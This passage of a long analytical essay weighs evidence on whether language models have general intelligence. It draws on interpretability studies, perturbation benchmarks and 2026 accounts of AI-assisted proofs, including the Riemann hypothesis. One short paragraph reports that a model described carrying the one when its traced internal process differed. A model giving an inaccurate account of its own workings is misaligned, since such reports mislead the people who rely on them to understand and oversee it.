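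This test is too strict. Every machine's behaviour has a full explanation in terms of its mechanism, so no machine could pass, although Vannacci says AGI is possible in principle. If neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, people would fail too. In *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, a longer version in Italian, Vannacci adds that a system is complex rather than mysterious if we know its architecture and what its training optimised. But knowing these things doesn't tell us what the training produced, just as knowing that natural selection optimised animals for reproduction doesn't tell us whether a particular animal can count. Leon Bergen makes a similar point about language models when he says "we do not understand why we were successful".

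The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better version of the objection in a comment on Daily Nous, where he argues that how a system came about is relevant evidence. A quick look is enough to identify fruit in a grocery store, but not if you know that people have been making convincing fakes. Similarly, a correct answer is weaker evidence of what someone knows if they might be reading it off a phone. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, adds that developers design language models to produce the signs we associate with thought. He considers it circular to use the same tests to build a system and to judge it.

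We can see how much this matters with Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result given general ability ÷ chance of the result given the alternative)

Suppose a test-taker either has general ability or reproduces stored answers and close variants. For a person, we might start with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of general ability, since nobody can memorise the internet. For a language model, we might start with even odds. If the model has a 90% chance of passing a published exam under either explanation, a pass leaves the odds even. If it has a 50% chance of solving a new kind of problem with general ability but a 5% chance with stored answers, solving it multiplies the odds by ten. Three such successes in unrelated areas would raise the odds to 1,000 to 1, the same as the starting odds for a person.

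The inference can therefore work for machines, but only with evidence that would be unlikely if the alternative were true. Many of the exam results in the expert tier are weak evidence because they don't meet this condition. Failures can also count against general ability. In the discussion of Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a commenter describes models that can draw a possum well but attach the label "ear" to its foot. This mistake would be surprising from a system with general ability, so it makes such ability less likely, although another commenter thinks it reflects image software that developers added separately.

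The calculation also depends on what the alternative explanation predicts. If models only retrieve stored answers, they should fail on new problems. The prediction is less clear if they perform "statistical approximation." If that means training gave them whatever abilities they needed to continue human text, it predicts the same successes as general intelligence does, and it explains where the intelligence came from rather than offering an alternative to it. Some critics avoid this difficulty by saying that models can only interpolate, or fill in between examples they have seen. But a commenter on Leiter Reports points out that text is so varied that almost any response to something new falls outside the examples. He would look for evidence inside the networks instead.

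### The top tier after September 2026

One critic in that discussion did make a clear prediction, writing in February 2026 that there was no evidence that language models could produce original proofs, and no reason to expect any. The AGI Society reports that in September OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an unreleased model produced the proof, and the company then used GPT-6 Astra to formalise and verify it. The model can't have copied a correct proof from its training text, because nobody had written one. If the proof holds, it is strong evidence against the stored-answers explanation, at least in mathematics.

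A correct proof would also bear on whether the superhuman tier has been reached. If that tier requires a breakthrough that very few people could achieve, the proof would meet it in one field. If it requires a revolution in how scientists think, such as relativity, solving a problem people had already posed may not be enough. Chen and colleagues don't need to settle this, because they never considered the superhuman tier necessary for general intelligence.

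Reaching it would not be sufficient either. A proof demonstrates depth, and a machine can have great depth in one field without breadth, as chess programs do. The AGI Society adds that when abilities are spread across several systems, no one system has them all, and the model that produced the proof was not the one Brockman and Huang were praising. Goertzel, who has used Astra, told Musser that it saves him time but does nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it still lacks a creative spark.

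## Whether models represent the world or only text

Critics and supporters of language models expect researchers to find different things inside a network. If a model has learned only which words tend to follow which, its internal activity should contain statistics about text. If it has a world model, an internal representation of how things are and how they change, some of that activity should correspond to things like a room, a street map or a force, and changing that activity should change the model's answers. Such a finding would be direct evidence that the model understands in the sense of having an internal model, though it wouldn't show whether the model consciously grasps anything.

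### How researchers look inside a network

Each layer of a network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called its activity, and passes them to the next layer. A *probe* is a small separate program that researchers train to read some property of the situation described in the text from these numbers. Suppose a model processes thousands of short stories in which somebody moves a key. Researchers train the probe on the model's activity after each story, along with the key's final location. They then check whether the probe can locate the key from the model's activity after new stories.

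A good score doesn't prove that the model keeps track of the key. The probe might be computing the answer from traces of the words, so researchers compare its score with a probe's score on an untrained network. The model might also contain the information without using it. Researchers test for this with an *intervention*, in which they change the activity so that the probe's output changes from "shelf" to "drawer", let the remaining layers run, and see whether the model now answers as if the key were in the drawer.

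A bad score isn't conclusive either, because the network may hold the information in a form that the probe can't read.

### A board inside a model that saw only moves

In Othello, two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was just a list of squares, such as C5 or E3. Nothing in the data indicated that the squares formed a grid, that there were two colours or that discs flipped.

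After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. Memorisation can't explain this, because when Li and colleagues trained another version without the games that open on C5, about a quarter of all possible games, its error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probe misread about 1.7% of squares, while similar probes on an untrained network misread about a quarter. Next, they edited the model's activity so that the probe read one square differently, and compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The model made an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked just as well on positions that no legal game can reach,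 so the model can't have been recalling what followed those positions in training.

Simpler *linear* probes, which use only weighted sums of the activity, were wrong about at least 20% of squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that these probes failed because they were trained to detect whether a disc was black or white, while the network recorded whether it belonged to the player about to move. Linear probes trained to detect ownership worked, and the researchers could edit the network's representation of the board by simple addition and subtraction. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Llama and Qwen, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

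Othello-GPT is a clear counterexample to the claim that a system trained to predict sequences can learn only surface statistics. The network saw only sequences of Othello moves, much as Bender and Koller's octopus receives only messages about islands it has never seen. It worked out from those sequences how the pieces were arranged on the board, and it used that arrangement to predict moves. Bender and Koller could still answer that nothing connects its squares to a real board.

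### Good directions from a bad map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied a harder case, the streets of Manhattan, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They represented the streets as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 one-way links and trained models on taxi rides between them. Each ride consisted of a start, a destination and a list of turns such as N, E or SW. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and a third from random walks.

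All three models predicted a legal turn nearly 100% of the time, and the shortest-route model found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places. But Vafa and colleagues also tested whether the models treated the same situation in the same way. Two taxis that reach the same intersection by different routes, with the same destination, can make exactly the same turns from there. On this test, the shortest-route model scored 0.10 out of 1 and the random-walk model scored 0.50. The map they reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. When they added random errors to genuine routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

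The models also handled detours poorly. When the researchers replaced a random 1% of the shortest-route model's turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, its success rate fell from 99% to 66%. The training routes averaged about 40 tokens, so roughly a third of rides would have included a detour. About a third failed, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to cause a failure.

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk model and found an accurate map. They could read the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. They also "teleported" the taxi from one intersection, X, to another, T. Each intersection has a characteristic pattern of activity, so the edit was

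new activity = old activity − 1.5 × (pattern for X) + 1.5 × (pattern for T)

Intersections X and T were both one move from the destination but required different turns. With the edit, the model took the turn that was correct from T in 93% of 200 trials. It never took that turn without the edit, and took it 8% of the time when the researchers used the patterns of random intersections instead.

Beckmann and colleagues attribute the bad routes to the model losing track of its position, even though its internal map is good. The network represents more than 4,500 intersections with 1,600 numbers, so their patterns overlap, and a strong signal for one intersection partly activates others. This rarely matters on rides like those in training, which started about 9 moves from the destination, but the test rides started a median of 32 moves away. Late in a long ride, if the destination is still far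 off, the signal for the true position weakens. Another intersection's pattern can then become stronger, and the model may take a turn that is legal only at that other intersection. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, but success under heavy detours rose only from 63% to 72%.

They ran the same tests on the other two models:

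| Training routes | Intersections read with at least 90% accuracy | Rides without an illegal turn | Same-situation score (out of 1) | Success under heavy detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 12.7% | 71.7% | 0.10 | 0% |
| Shortest, with simulated traffic | 17.1% | 74.7% | 0.05 | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 91.5% | 0.52 | 63.1% |

The original diagnosis therefore still looks right for the shortest-route models. The model that was best at finding the shortest route had a poor map, and its skill on ordinary rides hid this. Othello shows the same pattern. Vafa and colleagues found that a second model from Li and colleagues, trained on championship games, usually failed to recognise when two openings led to the same board. The model trained on random games passed that test. Expert players and taxi drivers use only a small part of what the rules allow, so a model can predict their moves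 well without learning the rest.

### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force between the sun and each planet. The force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that could predict orbits had also learned this force law.

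Researchers trained a model on 10 million simulated sequences of planets' positions, each from one solar system. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position in new systems. They then trained it further on examples of gravitational force and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law behind its new predictions. The program found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In one, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance. When the program was instead used with a simple method that started from the true masses, positions and velocities, it found the correct law every time.

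This is good evidence that a model can predict accurately without finding the underlying law. But Newton's law is a demanding standard for an internal model, since Kepler had a model of the solar system without knowing that law.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the network may have done something similar to Kepler. The paper attributes part of the failure to how the original study presented positions. That study cut each axis into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token, so two neighbouring points started out as unrelated as two random words. The trained model learned only roughly which bins were close together, which makes it hard to calculate a distance, let alone a force.

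Liu and colleagues gave their model ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise in training so that it learned to recover from small errors. When the model received 100 past positions, probes read the size and shape of the ellipse from its activity almost perfectly and the force less well. When it received only two, the result was reversed.

We can see why from a standard approximation for moving bodies:

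next position ≈ current position + (current position − previous position) + acceleration × (time step)²

A planet that moved 10 units in the last step would move another 10 if nothing pulled on it. Suppose it moves 9 instead. A model that has seen a long stretch of the orbit can predict the 9 by continuing the curve, but a model that has seen only two positions has to work out how much the sun's gravity changes the motion at that point, which amounts to calculating the force.

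The same kind of network can learn either model of the orbit, and training favours whichever predicts better from the available data. The model based on ellipses gave more accurate long-range predictions. Liu and colleagues chose the two-position limit because they already knew the form of Newton's law, so the experiment doesn't show that a network would discover the law unaided. They also used probes to find the force, which leaves open whether the network used it.

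### Tracing the steps inside a commercial model

Each network described so far learned a single small world. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a general-purpose model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Single neurons in such a model tend to respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers built an approximate copy in which 30 million artificial units, called *features*, replaced many of the neurons. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas. The researchers traced which features activate which others and drew a diagram of the steps toward an answer, a method called *circuit tracing*. They then tested the diagram by intervening in the original model.

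In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The diagram showed Dallas activating Texas, and Texas together with "capital" leading to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento. The diagram also showed a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, so the model used both recalled association and two-step reasoning to produce its answer.

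In another example, the model had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, the words leading up to the rhyme changed as well as the rhyme itself. In 25 other poems, they inserted the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the next line ended in the inserted word 70% of the time. Piantadosi and Hill had suspected that language models plan implicitly, and this is strong evidence that at least one model sometimes does. The researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, though they may have missed some.

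The model's arithmetic doesn't fit neatly with either side's view. To add 36 and 59, one set of features estimated that the sum was near 92. Another set, working like a memorised table, supplied the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. If the estimate is off by no more than five, the answer must be 95. Critics could fairly call this a rough rule combined with a lookup table. But the same table entry was active in very different contexts, including a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to supply the year 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers substituted the entry for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model had learned a piece of addition that it could apply to dates, tables and sums.

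When asked how it had added the numbers, the model described carrying the one. That explanation matched how people write about addition, but the diagram showed a different process. We should therefore be cautious about treating a model's own account, including the notes GPT-6 Astra writes while playing unfamiliar games, as evidence of how it works.

The best evidence in the study against the "only text" view comes from comparing languages. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Much of the processing ran through features common to all three languages, while separate features chose the language of the answer. The researchers then replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a suitable synonym in each language. These features can't represent particular strings of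 text, because the three prompts used different words. Claude 3.5 Haiku also shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, as we would expect if larger models relied less on wording.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured a small fraction of what was happening. They present their examples as proof that such mechanisms exist, without estimating how common the mechanisms are. Nanda, who worked on the Othello probes, describes in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* how his team turned to a more pragmatic approach, based on testable tasks that bear on safety problems in today's models.

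Specialists at the company that built the model couldn't use circuit tracing to explain how it reached most of its answers. This weakens Vannacci's argument that next-word prediction is enough to explain what models do. It also means that people who think models represent the world can't tell whether planned rhymes and shared concepts are typical or unusually clear examples.

### From small models to large ones

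Some networks build internal models and use them, so it is not true in general that networks represent only text. Others have patchy internal models, or have good ones but use them unreliably, so good answers alone don't show that a network has a coherent internal model.

It's harder to say how well findings from the small networks apply to the largest ones. The orbit model had only coordinates, while a commercial language model has also learned from textbooks that state Newton's law. But a few thousand intersections are far simpler than the world that text describes, and the researchers could compare the network's map with the true one. I expect the lesson about training data to apply to large models too. People write mostly about usual situations, just as taxi drivers mostly take sensible routes, so large models may represent common situations well and rarely described ones poorly.

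Direct tests of large models are few and ambiguous. In their 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 puzzles about seating three people in three chairs. It solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the full arrangement, but scored only 0.21 out of 1 on a test of whether it treated two sets of clues alike when both allowed the same arrangements. The low score suggests that GPT-4's model of the puzzle is incoherent, but the random-walk taxi model also did badly on a similar test even though its map was accurate.

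In the orbit study, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received 450 positions of a planet and ten values of the force on it, and had to predict the remaining force values. Most of their predictions were poor. But the models may still represent the law of gravitation. They may have failed to apply it because the prompt didn't label the values as forces, or they may have made mistakes in the hundreds of calculations.

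A more decisive experiment would combine the two approaches on a large current model. Researchers could describe an invented building, find where the model represents its layout, and edit that representation to move one door. They could then ask the model about routes, distances, fire exits and which rooms get noisy. If all the answers changed to fit the new layout, and this held for many kinds of invented situation, critics would have little reason to say that the model represents only text. Supporters should lower their confidence if edits usually changed only one answer, even after researchers had tried several ways of reading the layout, and if larger models did no better than smaller ones.

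## Whether models solve new problems or rework familiar ones

People outside an AI company can rarely inspect its best models, but they can run what researchers call a perturbation test, which changes the names and numbers in published problems. A model's score should fall if it has stored the published answers, but not if it has learned how to solve that kind of problem.

### What a falling score means

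Suppose a model has memorised a share *m* of the questions on a test and can work out a share *q* of any questions of that difficulty. It scores *m* + (1 − *m*)*q* on the original test. When researchers change every question, the stored answers become useless and the score drops to *q*. The gap between the two scores is

*m*(1 − *q*)

A model that has memorised half the questions and can work out 80% of any others scores 90% before the questions are changed and 80% after. If it could work out 98%, the gap would be only one point, even though it had memorised just as many. A small gap is therefore evidence of little memorisation only when the model often fails questions it hasn't memorised.

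The best-known test of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They took 100 school arithmetic problems from a popular benchmark and made 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. Most of the models they tested did worse on the new versions, and some small ones lost several points. GPT-4o's score fell only from 95.2% to 94.9%.

Then they added an irrelevant detail to each problem. In one, the task was to count the kiwis somebody had picked over three days, and the added detail was that five of them were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five. GPT-4o's score fell to about 63%, and the score of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, fell from about 95% to 77%.

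Memorisation can't explain both of GPT-4o's results. Under the formula, the result from changing the numbers implies that it had memorised about 6% of the questions, while the result from adding irrelevant details implies about 87%. The details must have exposed another weakness, probably a habit of using every number in the question. This is the kind of rough rule that critics suspect models of using, and a model could learn it from training data because school problems rarely contain useless numbers. Schoolchildren might learn it too, but the study had no human comparison group.

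*MATH-Perturb* (2025), by Kaixuan Huang and colleagues, used harder problems from competitions, altered slightly so that the wording looked much the same but the original method no longer worked. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 points lower on the altered problems, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking about 13. Some of the drop may come from the altered problems being harder than the originals, but the researchers also found models applying the old method where it didn't fit.

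### Apple's puzzles and the replies

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, varied the size of a problem while keeping its rules the same. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The same method works for any number of disks, but *n* disks need at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten.

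The Apple researchers gave this puzzle and three others to reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The models solved small versions but failed completely once the puzzles grew past a certain size. Near that size, they also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. On the Tower of Hanoi, they still failed when the prompt included the method for solving it.

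The most widely shared reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. Marcus points out in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that the reply was generated by an AI model, full of errors and meant as a joke. But other people made the reply's three objections seriously.

The objection that the models ran out of space doesn't explain why they had already failed by ten disks. If each move takes about ten tokens, ten disks need only about 10,000 tokens, well under the limit of 64,000. Thirteen disks would exceed it, at some 82,000. A stronger objection is that a long list of moves tests accuracy as well as reasoning. By LeCun's formula for compounding errors, a model with a 1% chance of a slip on each move would complete five disks 73% of the time, eight disks 8% of the time and ten disks almost never. A small, constant error rate could therefore produce what looks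 like a sudden collapse.

The Apple researchers had evidence that length wasn't the whole explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make the 31 moves needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, but it failed at a shorter puzzle called River Crossing, in which pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left together. The puzzle takes 11 moves with three pairs, and the model usually went wrong after about four. The researchers suggested that it had seen few examples of River Crossing in training.

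Critics of the study also noticed that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three. The researchers had marked models as failing these impossible puzzles, so those results can't be used to judge the models. The three-pair version is solvable, so failures on it still count.

The remaining objection is that models which couldn't list the moves could write a short program to produce them. This is weak evidence of reasoning, because the program is a standard textbook exercise, but the program is more useful than the list to anyone who wants the puzzle solved. Marcus takes this as support for hybrids that combine neural networks with conventional algorithms. He cites a 2026 study from Tufts University in which a hybrid robot system succeeded on 95% of attempts at a three-block version of the Tower of Hanoi, against 34% for the best system built on a language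 model. On a four-block version that none of the systems had seen, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the language-model systems never did. But even the best of those systems failed about two thirds of the time on the easier version, so the study gives little evidence about whether a skill they had mastered would extend to larger puzzles.

### Which failures have gone

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a 2026 review from Caltech and Stanford, collects the published evidence and distinguishes failures that come from how models are built, failures confined to particular subjects, and answers that change when the wording changes slightly. In *LLM "reasoning" continues to be deeply flawed*, Marcus takes the review as proof that even the latest reasoning models have major problems. The review is good evidence that models can fail in many ways, but it covers models of different ages,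 so it doesn't show how often a current one makes each mistake. The perturbation scores have the same limitation because they come from models from 2024 and early 2025, not GPT-6 Astra.

Language models have clearly overcome some of their earlier failures. The best models can solve a school problem when its numbers change, as GPT-4o already could in 2024. They can also solve hard problems that are new. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems written for that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Models can also handle long, exact arguments when software checks their steps, and have helped write proofs hundreds of thousands of lines long. Irrelevant details may still mislead them, however. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still listed this as a weakness.

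### Problems without a known answer

Unsolved problems are a stricter test than perturbed ones, which still resemble problems the model may have seen. No correct solution to an unsolved problem exists for the model to have stored. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* now has a version made up only of problems that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to solve and whose answers a program can check.

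Testers have to make sure that nobody has already solved the problem. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, explained that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that Bloom had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. This retrieval was useful, but GPT-5 had not solved the problems itself.

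The next year's results, which Shurui Liu (2026) recounts in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, were different. In February, eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas, or intermediate results, from their current research. Google DeepMind's system proved six of them, according to most assessors. OpenAI (2026) reported that at least five of its own model's proofs were probably correct. It had also believed a sixth until outside experts found it was wrong. In May, an OpenAI model used tools from a distant part of number theory to disprove an Erdős conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians checked the argument and wrote an explanation of it.

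On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that an average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If each family represents one problem, the model made publishable progress on about one in eleven of the problems.

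OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It revised fourteen more. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, read thirty manuscripts in his field and thought seven of them relevant. About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the others to be correct or fixable, but some to contain possibly serious errors, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve. Those failures would show how reliable the model is and which kinds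 of problem it fails to solve, but they wouldn't make its successes any less new.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function takes a number *s* and returns the sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + …. Mathematicians have extended the function to values of *s* where the sum has no finite value. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from the negative even integers, every *s* that makes the function zero is a complex number with real part ½. These zeros determine how regularly the primes are spread. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the usual formula for estimating that number is off by about 38,000. If Riemann was right, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number we count up to.

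In August 2026, Claude was asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and reached a lesser result. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie where Riemann predicted, and Anthropic reported that Claude raised this bound to 67.2%. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he had found a full proof with an internal version of Claude after about six weeks of work. The proof also covers a generalised form of the hypothesis.

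Alpöge chose the approach. In the announcement, which the blog thezvi quotes at length, he says he had the models trying to combine two very different ideas from a simplified version of the problem, and then he found the right setting for it. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me". He counts tens of surprising contributions from Claude and describes one.

Mathematicians long ago proved a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, relies on repeated roots. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 roots, counting repeats, so if every point in a set is a tenfold root, the set has at most 100 points. Differentiating a polynomial makes repeated roots easy to detect, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into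 another. Each lift would replace one repetition of a root. Claude proposed using a chain of √*X* lifts for a sum over the primes up to *X*, or a thousand lifts when *X* is a million.

According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo outlined the proof's central idea in 15 steps. The proof constructs mathematical objects that must be highly divisible but can't be very large. These requirements conflict, much as they do for ordinary numbers, where a positive number divisible by 2^20 must be at least 1,048,576. The conflict limits how irregular the primes can be.

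Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code. Lean's checker is a small program that rejects any step that doesn't follow from the rules of logic. It doesn't check whether the statement being proved is the one mathematicians care about, so people have to confirm that separately. On 21 November, the organisation that develops Lean and the one that supports its main mathematics library certified both the statement and the proof after using several independent checkers, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

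The Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz called Alpöge and Claude "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse", according to The Algorithmic Bridge. We can't tell from this one case how well Claude would have done without Alpöge. His account doesn't suggest that Claude would have chosen the same approach alone, or that he could have finished the proof without Claude, since he admits in a footnote that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. OpenAI's model had less help with most of its 4,000 problems. In another recent case, *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q[i]* (2026), a mathematician supplied the idea for proving a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the first proof, and the mathematician improved it.

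### Old ideas in new combinations

These results rule out the theory that language models only retrieve stored answers. Nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for Claude to copy. Alessandro Maria Masullo had been writing a proof without AI and had shown a draft to other mathematicians, but his draft takes a different approach and he says it is far from ready.

The checker doesn't explain the model's success either, because Lean rejects bad steps but doesn't suggest good ones. If each step of a proof offered only ten choices, a 100-step proof would be one of 10^100 possibilities, far too many to try. The model has to propose promising steps often enough for the checking to be useful.

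There is good evidence for a weaker form of the criticism, that models combine other people's ideas. Experts told Scientific American that two of the best results OpenAI announced in August 2026 used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Some researchers suspected that the company's model had also drawn on their unpublished work. Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge made a similar complaint about OpenAI's September proof on the Navier–Stokes equations for a fluid under an outside force, but OpenAI denied it. Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a proof of the harder case, with no outside force, on the day of the Riemann announcement. They also used AI heavily.

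Claude's August result on the zeros of the zeta function is a clearer example because the published results it combines are known. Ye (2026), in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, derives the same bound from the papers of Enrico Bombieri and of Ram Murty and Alexandru Zaharescu, and asks whether someone could have combined them 26 years before Claude did. If so, Claude reworked familiar material. But the specialists who knew that material best had not seen what could be proved with it. Much good human mathematics also consists of noticing that two known ideas fit together, so such reworking is an achievement for a machine too.

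OpenAI's October release included a proof of another weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which excludes zeros with real part above 7/8. Jonathan Keating of Oxford says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that the proof uses many things people had toyed with but never put together. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University later condensed the argument to half a page.

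The full proof may be different. Keating's first impression was that it used "completely different ingredients". Terence Tao of UCLA had said in March that mathematicians prized the problem partly because they were fairly sure that solving it would require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Claude's use of theta lifts looks like a new connection. James Maynard, also of Oxford, thinks it is too early to say how much of the proof is new theory and how much is existing technique.

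Critics can also shift the test from solving problems to posing them. Mathematicians worked on Riemann's conjecture for 167 years, and The Algorithmic Bridge argues that proving it doesn't make a machine the equal of the person who thought of it. Posing problems would be a good test of originality, but it is unclear how well current models would do. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model came up with some of the problems it solved in October, because the questions were so specific or contradicted what experts believed. OpenAI didn't answer when journalists asked.

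### Where no program can check the answer

Mathematics suits language models because developers can train them on problems whose solutions a program can check, and the models can also use a checker while they work. A model may try thousands of bad arguments and keep the one that passes. A verified proof therefore doesn't show how often the model is right without a checker.

If Sutherland is right that most of OpenAI's unformalised manuscripts are correct or fixable, the model that wrote them can write sound research mathematics in ordinary language. But it can also overlook its own mistakes. Liu describes OSVerify, a program in which one AI agent looks for errors in a proof and another confirms them. Running on GPT-6 Astra, it found mistakes in 11 of OpenAI's manuscripts. In another case, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found nothing wrong with a proof in 12 rounds of review,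 while OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found an error. Liu, who works with the people who built OSVerify, chose these examples, so they don't establish how often models miss errors. They do show that the review procedure can matter more than using the newest model.

The Riemann proof supports part of Marcus's case for hybrids, because it came from a neural network working with a mathematician and a conventional program that applies exact rules. It also counts against the idea that the network contributes only routine pattern recognition, because the program couldn't have suggested the chain of theta lifts.

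The proof's implications are much less clear for work that has no equivalent of Lean. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that this kind of intelligence may not extend far beyond subjects like mathematics and coding. A model could then solve the hardest problems in those subjects and still struggle to plan a wedding. Current models do perform worse on open-ended tasks, and in unfamiliar games they have to discover the rules, which a mathematician states in advance.

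### Knowing that a theorem is true

Many mathematicians were unhappy with how the answer was found. "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did," Tao said, comparing it to strip-mining, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. Radziwiłł said the object of mathematics is to ask why, a question the proof didn't answer. Brian Conrad of Stanford thought it outrageous to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. The Association for Human Mathematics had objected to OpenAI's October release on similar grounds. It rejected the claim that the manuscripts advanced the subject and called for science "that centres human understanding", as The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reports.

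Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago agrees that understanding is the goal, but he defends Alpöge. In Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Calegari compares Alpöge to someone who has found the right volume in a library of every possible book. "Now the work on RH can begin," Calegari wrote.

Alpöge admitted that his code was "full of garbage", and that his claim to have a written version of more than 250,000 pages, which several newspapers repeated, was a joke. Within five days, Luke Sernau and other Anthropic staff had used Claude to cut the code from 17 million lines to 76,000, and had made a more readable version of about 300,000 lines, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). They could remove material without fear of breaking the proof because Lean could check each shortened version. Two accounts in ordinary mathematical language,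 of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, have also appeared, but AI wrote much of both and no person has fully reviewed them.

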